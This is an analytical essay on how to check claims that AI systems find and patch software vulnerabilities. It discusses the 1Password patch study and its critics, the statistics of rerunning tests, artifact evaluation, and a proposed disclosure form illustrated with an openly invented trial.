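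The 86% is an upper bound on full repairs among the 3,067 patches. A patch that fails to stop the supplied exploit can't be a full repair, while one that stops it may still leave another route open or break something else. According to Wheeler, Trail of Bits warned against reading the figure as a repair rate. The bound doesn't apply to the other patches, which may have done better or worse. Wheeler doesn't explain how Trail of Bits arrived at 3,067, which is about half of the number that 1Password graded.

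Other studies have found a similar gap between stopping an attack and repairing the flaw. In the Northwestern study of 112 flaws, the newest model stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time. PatchBench, a 2026 benchmark that Wheeler also cites, used stricter checks, and its best agent repaired 59% of the flaws. Outside security, METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI code changes that passed a benchmark's tests, although the agents had no chance to respond to feedback. All of these rates are well above 1Password's 26%, but 1Password deliberately chose hard cases.

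### How much the criticisms matter

The complaint about wrong instructions is partly an objection to the study's purpose, since Mierczuk and colleagues deliberately included some bad information to see what happens when developers give it to a model. The 26% is therefore an average over a mix of prompts they chose, and a different mix would have given a different number. Clean fixes made up 15% of patches when the prompt had wrong information about the cause or the repair, and 31% when it had only vetted, correct guidance. By the team's own grading, removing the bad advice would have raised the result by about five percentage points, which explains little of the gap between 26% and 86%.

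The limits on testing and reasoning may have mattered more. In the Northwestern study, telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on C and C++ flaws by 20 percentage points. Default settings are reasonable for studying ordinary use, but poor for supporting a claim about what the best models can do.

The grading had problems too. Each model graded its own patches and the other model's, and the team averaged the results. In flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), the blogger Davi Ottenheimer cited a passage in the paper showing that these grades matched the team's human review only 65.9% of the time. He also noted that the official fix for the Linux flaw, which the graders used as their answer key, contained a small bug that the kernel's developers corrected in their next change. By his account, the paper reports that 248 of the models'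 783 patches for that flaw contained the same bug, and that the graders caught it in only 24.

If each of the 224 missed patches counts as adding a new vulnerability, the overall rate rises from 4.5% to about 8%. This error made the AI patches look better than they were, but the prompts and settings probably made them look worse. Nobody has published a figure that corrects for both. With only six flaws, and large differences between them, even perfect grading would not give a reliable rate for complex flaws in general.

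Ottenheimer accused 1Password of deliberate deception. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's own description of the grading errors, though he is right that it left the headline figures unchanged. He also noted that the paper has no human baseline. Without one, nobody knows whether people would have done much better than 26% on their first attempt, and the Linux developers' first fix was also faulty.

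### What made the review possible, and the reply

1Password had released all 6,480 patches, including the 400 it excluded, along with the software it used to generate and compare them. Outsiders could test the patches and read the prompts without paying for new model runs. If the company had published only its percentages, critics could have questioned the design but could not have checked the counts. A study that releases less will attract fewer specific criticisms, but that is not a sign of quality.

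The closest thing to a reply came in a revision dated October 26. The revised announcement doesn't name Trail of Bits or discuss the 86%. It defends the constraints as plausible for developers, but concedes that they "may have limited what agentic patching tools could produce". *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* (山下, 2026) reports that the paper's new title refers to "Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities" instead of "Frontier Models". The 26.0% is unchanged. Keith Hoodlet, one of the three original authors, is not an author of the updates.

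The two versions also describe the original hypothesis differently. In August, the authors wrote that they had expected the models to fail or add new flaws more than 30% of the time. In the revised announcement, they wrote that they had expected a success rate above 67%. Both could describe a team that expected about a third of the patches to fail, but the results confirmed the first prediction and contradicted the second. A dated plan would have shown which one the team was testing.

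The correction spread more slowly than the original numbers. Wheeler observed that news summaries often left out the restriction to complex flaws. Nearly four weeks after the Trail of Bits review, Bressers (2026) introduced the study as "a breath of fresh air" in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. The December article by 山下 states in its headline that three in four AI patches are defective.

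### Reviewers with an interest in the result

Trail of Bits was not a neutral reviewer, because it was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, and the FLAWED paper had criticized two patches from that program. The program also funded Calif's PHP audit. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes the firm's engineers' work on 19 projects in the first week. *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) reports that Trail of Bits was the most recent former employer of all three FLAWED authors. Hussain disclosed having worked there too.

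These ties are a reason to check the review, and anyone can use the released data to run the exploits against the patches and see whether 86% is right. The ties matter more for judgments that outsiders can't repeat, such as whether the prompts were unfair or which result belongs in the headline. If a company hires a reviewer to read confidential transcripts, readers can't check the reviewer's conclusions, so payment and past employment deserve more weight there than in a public reanalysis.

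Independent work can also be careless. Hussain found arithmetic errors and missing citations in the FLAWED paper, and pointed out that its "peer review" consisted of comments from three people in the industry. Hussain still wanted groups outside the leading AI companies to do more such work, but to a higher standard.

### Rerunning the system

Rerunning shows whether the AI can do its part again, but a failed attempt is easy to misread. Suppose a system finds a certain flaw in 8% of runs, as o3 did in Heelan's test. A reviewer who runs it 20 times will see no successes with probability 0.92²⁰, or about 19%. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the reviewer needs 36 runs. At the usual 95% level, 20 failures in 20 runs rule out only success rates above about 14%. They would be strong evidence against a claim that the system "reliably" finds such flaws, but weak evidence against a claim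 that it found one once.

A claim based on a single success, like the wp2shell discovery that two other teams reproduced as an attack, gives a reviewer no success rate to test. If the original team reports 3 successes in 40 runs, the reviewer knows what rate to expect and can plan enough runs to check it.

Repeating a study can be expensive. Rerunning all 6,480 of 1Password's attempts would cost about $16,000, at its average of $2.11 per attempt with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude, not counting the time needed to judge the patches. A reviewer could spend far less by rerunning a random sample that covered all six flaws and every type of prompt.

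Even a well-funded reviewer can't repeat a test if the model is no longer available. Companies retire old versions, and a successor with a similar name is a different system. Success with the successor makes the original claim more plausible but doesn't confirm it, and failure may be due to the change in model. Models that anyone can download avoid this problem, because a reviewer with suitable hardware can run the same copy years later. For other models, the team could ask the provider how long the exact version will stay available and state the date in its report.

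Restricted access causes a similar problem. Mierczuk and colleagues used special security programs at both companies, so a reviewer with an ordinary account might get refusals on tasks where the team got patches. Providers can also change safeguards after a study, so a reviewer should count refusals separately from failed attempts.

The software around the model can also distort the results of a rerun. The Northwestern researchers found that a hidden background check in Claude Code made commands stall, which made the model appear to be struggling. In another case, an agent wrote a correct fix, but the benchmark scored it as a failure because a test the agent had written conflicted with the maintainers' test file. Reviewers who see a much lower success rate than the original team should read some of the failed transcripts before they reject the claim.

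### Repeating the comparison

Checking an uplift claim requires rerunning the baseline as well as the AI side. If a firm reports that its AI doubled the number of flaws found, a reviewer who reruns only the AI side can confirm at most one of the two numbers being compared, and can't tell whether the baseline was unusually weak.

Comparisons between AI systems are the easiest to repeat. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes testing newer agents in the same setting and on the same 63 vulnerabilities as an earlier study, in which Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 33. The best combination of model and agent software in early 2026 repaired about 45, and the weakest about 36. Both the models and the software had changed, so the gain can't be attributed to either alone. Some of it may also come from newer models having seen the old vulnerabilities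 in training.

Comparisons with people are much harder to repeat, because a reviewer has to recruit and pay new participants, and the model will often be out of date by the time the study is finished. For most announcements, nobody will repeat the comparison. A reader can still ask for the raw counts on both sides and recalculate the uncertainty, which often shows that the original comparison was too small to support the claim.

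### Artifact evaluation

Some security conferences already do some of this checking. Since 2020, authors with papers accepted at USENIX Security, a leading conference, have been able to submit their artifacts (code, data and instructions) to a separate committee. Its members, mostly graduate students and other early-career researchers, award badges for artifacts that are publicly available, that work as described, and that reproduce the paper's main results. Several other security conferences have similar committees.

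The process catches missing files, broken programs and numbers that don't follow from the data. It also gives authors a reason to tidy their materials while they still remember how everything works, which helps anyone who later reanalyzes the study.

But evaluators normally run a paper's own code on its own data, so they can reproduce a mistake along with the result. If 1Password had submitted the FLAWED materials, a committee would probably have obtained something close to 26% and awarded the badge. The materials would have included the misleading prompts, the faulty Linux fix and the unreliable graders, so repeating the calculation would not have exposed them. 1Password found the grading faults itself and reported them in the paper, and Trail of Bits raised the problem with the prompts.

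Evaluators also have a deadline and little money, so when a result depends on thousands of paid model runs, they may only be able to recalculate the percentages from saved outputs, which is a reanalysis rather than a rerun. Authors can usually withhold dangerous material such as working exploits, but then the committee can't check the results that depend on it. The evaluation normally comes after the conference has accepted the paper, so a missing badge rarely has serious consequences.

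The biggest gap is that a company announcing an AI discovery on its own website never goes before such a committee. It could still prepare its materials as if for one, and ask outsiders who didn't work on the project to follow the instructions on a clean machine. The company should then state exactly what the outsiders did, because "independently reproduced" could mean anything from opening one test file to repeating the whole campaign.

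## The disclosure form and who could require it

Outsiders can check only what a team has written down, and no existing rule covers all the information needed for the checks described so far. The proposed form below combines items from medical checklists, software projects' rules and the recent security cases. Nobody has tested whether it would improve claims.

### One form with three levels

How much a team should disclose depends on what it claims. A private bug report claims that a flaw exists, so it needs only a few lines about AI. A public announcement that AI discovered a flaw also needs evidence of who did what. A general claim that AI makes security research faster or more productive needs evidence from work done without AI. Each level of disclosure includes the items from the levels below it.

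| Item | Bug report | Public claim of an AI discovery | Claim of general uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | What an attacker could do | The stages the AI completed, and what would prove this wrong | The outcome measured and the size of the effect |
| Proof | Steps or a test file, and the version tested | Who else reproduced it | Who confirmed the findings, and whether they knew which side used AI |
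| AI system | Model and tool, and whether the public can use them | Exact version, safeguards, settings, scaffold, internet access | The same for every system compared |
| People | What a person contributed and checked | Prompts, hints and a log of interventions | Skills and hours on both sides |
| Targets | – | Why the team chose this software, and who had examined it before | The rule for choosing them |
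| Attempts | – | All runs, including failures and other targets | Candidates, duplicates, false alarms, confirmed vulnerabilities |
| Cost | – | Tokens, price and hours of work | The same for both sides |
| Baseline | – | What the team measured, or "not measured" | The comparison as carried out, with raw counts and uncertainty |
| Plan | – | The original goal, if it changed | A dated plan and every later change |
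| Interests | – | Who paid, who makes the AI, who approved the text | Who analyzed the data |
| Records | – | What the team is withholding, why and until when | The data, and a vetted reader's statement on anything secret |

A team can answer any item with "impossible to find out", "not recorded" or "withheld", as long as it picks the right one. The first level should take a couple of minutes. For the Pixlark flaw, the firm's lines about AI might read:

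> An AI agent ([model and version], publicly available) noticed the fault and built the test image. An engineer suggested using two color profiles, then reproduced the crash on a clean phone. We have not tested tablets.

Maintainers can use this at once when they decide on an embargo.

The second level can fit on a page. Kues's post about the WordPress attack already covered most of it. But a single phrase, such as "in two days instead of two months", can move an announcement to the third level.

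### The forty-project trial on the form

In the invented trial of 40 open-source projects, outside reviewers confirmed 18 vulnerabilities in the half where engineers used AI and 9 in the other half. The table shows the third level completed for that trial, with more invented details and a grade for each entry based on what a reader may conclude from it.

| Item | The firm's entry | What a reader may conclude |
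|---|---|---|
| Claim | Twice as many vulnerabilities with AI, interval 0.9 to 4.5 times | A doubling is the best estimate, but AI may have made no difference |
| Proof | Reviewers didn't know which side a report came from | The 27 vulnerabilities are very probably real |
| AI system | One exact model version and scaffold, internet off | Other models may do better or worse |
| People | Ten engineers, each with two AI projects and two others, 25 hours per project | Differences in skill between engineers don't explain the result |
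| Practice | All ten had used AI daily for a year | They may have been slower than usual without it, which would inflate the effect |
| Targets | Drawn at random from 300 C libraries, then assigned by lot | The result applies to those libraries, not to web applications |
| Attempts | 65 reports to reviewers with AI, 14 without | There were 47 false alarms with AI and 5 without |
| Baseline | Fuzzers and static analysis on both sides | The AI's effect is on top of ordinary tools |
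| Plan | Hash published nine days before the first run, no changes | The firm didn't choose the outcome after seeing the results |
| Interests | The firm sells the AI service and paid the reviewers | The firm's wording deserves more suspicion than its counts |
| Records | Transcripts sealed until the patches are out | Nobody outside can yet check the AI's share |

False alarms change the result most. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), a guide from OpenSSF and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, estimates that a developer needs one to eight hours to review a vulnerability report. At four hours each, reviewers would spend 260 hours on the reports produced with AI and 56 on those produced without it. Adding the 500 hours that engineers spent on each side gives one confirmed vulnerability per 42 hours with AI and one per 62 hours without, so the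 gain shrinks from a factor of 2 to about 1.5. Outside a trial, volunteers would do much of that reviewing, and a headline about twice as many flaws would leave out their work.

The form strongly supports the existence claims, weakly supports the uplift claim, and does not yet support the contribution claim. The firm could truthfully announce that its engineers found 18 vulnerabilities with AI and 9 without, and that the difference may be due to chance, but not that AI doubles productivity. A points system would hide these differences in support, because the firm answered every item and would get full marks for an inconclusive result.

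### What current rules ask for

AI developers' own policies cover part of the disclosure form. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company's reports on other people's software typically include the impact, the affected versions and, where possible, a way to reproduce the flaw, and a security engineer reviews each report. OpenAI credits "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark" by default but "may" instead name individuals, systems or agents. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) describes this as "attribution when relevant". The default credit doesn't show maintainers whether a person or an agent found the flaw.

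Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* is clearer on this point. Under the policy, reports from AI-powered discovery will be "clearly labeled as such", and any suggested patch will carry a label giving its origin. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to naming the model, the detail missing when curl received its 45 findings. It also states that each report "generally" reflects a finding that a human researcher has confirmed, so some reports may contain unchecked findings.

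Software projects differ on whether they want to know if a reporter used AI. Under curl's contribution guidelines as of April 2026, anyone who had asked an AI to look for problems had to "reveal this fact" and verify the result. curl's disclosure policy also asks reporters to write "in your own human voice". Reports written this way save maintainers time but lack the stylistic signs of AI use, so maintainers depend more on the reporter's honesty. According to Daubois, PHP's team welcomes AI-written reports if the sender has reproduced the issue, checked it against PHP's policy and understood it. Aniszczyk and colleagues advise researchers to be clear about "if and how" they used AI, which goes further than most rules by including the "how".

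Bug bounty programs, which pay researchers for valid reports, mostly ignore how a bug was found. HackerOne's *Code of Conduct*, which governs a large bounty platform, encourages AI use and requires a person to validate every finding, but it does not generally require researchers to disclose that they used AI. GitHub's *Raising the bar*, on the company's own program, defends this approach by arguing that the quality of the work matters and the tools don't.

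Security conferences differ in how much disclosure of AI use they require. *ChatGPT, is this real?* (Vansteenhuyse, 2026) compares the 2026 policies of the four leading ones. ACM CCS and IEEE S&P require a structured disclosure, and IEEE S&P asks authors to report even grammar checks. USENIX Security doesn't require a dedicated section, and the USENIX call for papers for 2027 asks authors only to accept responsibility and to have reviewed all AI-generated content as if they had written it. PoPETs, a venue for privacy research, requires disclosure both to reviewers and in the published paper, and doesn't count the statement towards the page limit.

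| Rule | Disclosure of AI use | Evidence | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own findings | Optional, in the credit | Reproduction steps where possible | An engineer reviews |
| Anthropic, own findings | Required | A confirmed finding, "generally" | A researcher reviews, "generally" |
| curl | Required if AI looked for the flaw | A verified finding | The reporter verifies and writes |
| Daubois, for PHP | Not required | A reproduced finding | The reporter must understand it |
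| Aniszczyk and colleagues | Advised, including how | Proof of concept, with tests and a patch if possible | The project decides what it accepts |
| HackerOne | Not required | Reproducible proof of concept | A person validates |
| GitHub | Not required | Steps to reproduce, with evidence | The researcher is accountable |
| USENIX, 2027 papers | Not required | Code and data, or a reason for withholding them | The authors are accountable |

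Together, these rules cover most of the form's first level. None of the eight covers how many runs a finding took, what hints people gave or what the baseline was. That is reasonable for rules designed to process reports and papers, but it means following them does little to support an uplift claim.

### Who could enforce it

Maintainers can enforce the first level because they can close any report that lacks it. They also write the advisory, so they can decline to call a flaw "AI-discovered" until the reporter explains what the AI did. curl publishes every vulnerability report after handling it, whether or not the flaw was real, so anyone could compare what a company wrote about AI in its report with what it later announced.

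Bounty platforms could enforce disclosure by withholding payments and accounts. HackerOne already penalizes people who flood programs with unverified reports, first with a final warning, then a 12-month ban, then a permanent ban. It could apply the same penalties to false statements about AI. Lee (2026) reports in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the platform now requires identity verification for its bounty programs, which makes bans harder to evade. Report volume in the third quarter of 2026 was 130% higher than a year earlier, and software agents handle close to half of it. These agents could easily detect an empty field on the form, but someone would have to read the transcripts to detect a false answer.

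The organizations that assign CVE identifiers could ask what role AI played, but they shouldn't withhold an identifier over it. Users need the identifier to track a patch, whoever found the flaw. Extra questions could also cause delays. Daubois wrote that some reports already wait weeks in GitHub's advisory queue, though PHP avoids that wait by assigning its own identifiers, as curl does. It would be safer to publish the record first and add the AI's role to the credits later. The CVE Program has more leverage over the AI companies in its pilot, since it sets the conditions for joining. It could require them to state which model they used and at which stages.

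Conferences can demand the most from individual researchers because researchers need publications. USENIX already accepts papers only on the condition that authors release any code and data they can share. It could require the third level of the form for any paper that claims uplift. PoPETs can reject papers that break its AI policy and, in serious cases, report authors to their institutions.

Buyers can influence companies that never submit papers, because they can refuse to pay. A bank choosing a scanner could ask for the third level, then have the vendor scan some of the bank's code that contains flaws only the bank knows about. The contract could tie payment to findings that the bank's engineers accept. A small business doesn't have this leverage, so it would depend on larger customers publishing their results.

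Model providers can set conditions too. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic had required partners in Project Glasswing to keep their findings inside the program, and in May began letting them share findings, tools and code with outsiders. Since a provider can restrict disclosure through its access terms, it could also use those terms to require disclosure, for example by making partners publish their failures along with their successes.

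Regulators have the strongest powers, but the duties they are introducing don't cover how a company found a flaw. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to report vulnerabilities to the projects whose code they use and to list the components in their products. Aniszczyk and colleagues add that the fines are steep. A regulator has good reason to ask for the third level when a company relies on an uplift claim to set a model's risk rating or to win a public contract, and it could send an inspector to read the sealed records.

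A company can also bind itself by publishing dated commitments. VulnCheck used Anthropic's ledger to show which findings were overdue and to count another 168 due within a month, though it could not compel Anthropic to publish them.

### Matching the demand to the claimant

The level of disclosure required should depend on the weight of the claim, and the gaps excused should depend on the claimant's resources. Otto, the reporter who found a WordPress flaw with two free models, published a discovery claim, so he should complete the second level. But a novice using free chatbots can fairly answer "not recorded" when asked for token counts. OpenAI has no such excuse for a pipeline that used $1.2 million of its models' time in one run, because a company working at that scale needs logs to manage the work.

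Aniszczyk and colleagues describe a divide between developers who can afford AI tools and those who can't. Readers would widen that divide if they dismissed every discovery claim that lacked expensive evidence, because a lone researcher's true account would count for less than a large firm's.

A small budget doesn't excuse a team from every requirement, though. Counting failed runs takes little work, as Heelan's test of o3 showed, and a team that can't afford to run a comparison can leave comparative claims out of its announcement. The third level should apply even to small teams when a claim could change a model's safeguards or a government's plans, because the people who act on the claim could pay for the missing evidence.

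### What computer scientists disclose

AI disclosure rules in computer science are common but vague. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, published in August 2026, examined 65 leading conferences and found that 35 had a disclosure policy. The four major professional societies also had policies, but none specified which details authors should give.

In a survey, 109 researchers rated how necessary disclosing AI use was for 21 research tasks, on a scale from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always needed). The average was 2.95. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by almost as much when a person led the work and checked it closely.

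The study then used a language model to find and classify 13,867 disclosure statements. They came from 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of the 3,216 accepted at EMNLP 2025. Authors mostly disclosed the uses that readers cared about least.

| Task | Readers' rating | Share of ICLR statements | Share of EMNLP statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
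| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Writing or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing text | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

This doesn't show that authors hid the more important uses, because far more people probably use AI to polish text than to generate data, and the audit covered only what authors chose to disclose. The statements fell short more clearly on responsibility. Of the survey respondents, 71% expected a statement that the authors take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP ones included this. The respondents were volunteers recruited largely through professional networks, so other readers may want something different.

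Fewer than half of the respondents wanted to know which model the authors had used. Respondents gave the lowest priority to a list of tasks done without AI, though almost half of the ICLR statements included one. A security form should keep both items. The model is only a detail of the method in other papers, but uplift claims often advertise it. The list of tasks done without AI shows how much of the credit belongs to people.

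### Burden and honesty

The most practical objection is that volunteers already have too much to read. Curl has recently received about ten reports a day, so first-level lines that take 30 seconds to read in each report would add five minutes a day. Assessing those reports takes at least ten hours by Aniszczyk and colleagues' estimate. The reporter writes the lines, and the maintainers don't have to verify them. The objection is much stronger against the higher levels, which take far longer to check. Buyers, conferences and journalists should do that checking, because they rely on the claim.

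Disclosure rules can also penalize honest reporters. In May 2025, curl began asking every reporter on HackerOne whether they had used AI, and warned that those who said yes could expect a "stream of proof of actual intelligence follow-up questions" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). The suspicion was understandable, since the project had not yet seen a valid report made with AI help, but the policy gave careful reporters who had used AI a good reason to answer no. The incentive is stronger in projects that refuse AI reports altogether, which Aniszczyk and colleagues regard as a legitimate choice. These projects may leave a real flaw unfixed because its reporter admitted using AI, even though they would have fixed it had the reporter lied.

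A bug tracker could reduce this problem by hiding the answers about AI until a maintainer has reproduced the flaw or rejected the report, then showing them in time for the decision about an embargo. The computer science study similarly suggests hiding disclosures about language help from reviewers, because they may reveal that an author is not a native English speaker. Maintainers would lose a quick way to filter out bad reports, but a required proof of concept filters them better. Penalties should apply to false answers, never to the use of AI. HackerOne already pays the same bounty for a flaw that an AI agent helped to find, so its users lose no money by disclosing that help.

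### Copied answers and universal AI use

Mandatory statements can become a formality. The computer science study found the same disclosure, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. It contained every detail that readers expected: a description of the language editing, a denial that AI had shaped the research and an acceptance of full responsibility. It may have been accurate in some of those papers, but readers could not tell that from the text. The study's proposed remedy is a standard template, which could produce more identical statements.

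The security form is harder to copy because most of its fields are for numbers, dates and versions, which two campaigns would rarely share. People can still invent these entries, so somebody has to check at least a few. If a platform requested the transcripts behind a random 5% of paid reports, a researcher who made false statements in 30 paid reports would have about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of having at least one of them checked. Without any checks, the form would probably end up like the ICLR statements.

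The last objection is that AI use will soon be too common to be worth mentioning. For a yes-or-no question, this is already nearly true of curl's reporters and of penetration testers. If nearly everyone ticks "yes", a maintainer learns nothing from the answer.

Details of who did what remain informative. Vansteenhuyse's study of conference papers relied heavily on AI and describes how. GPT-5.2 proposed eight research questions, three of which were kept, while the comparison of conference policies was compiled by hand. This lets readers tell which parts to credit to the model, which a statement like "we used AI" would not.

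Once everyone uses AI, unaided baselines will be harder to find. Buyers will then care more about whether a new system beats the one they already have, so last year's model can serve as the baseline.
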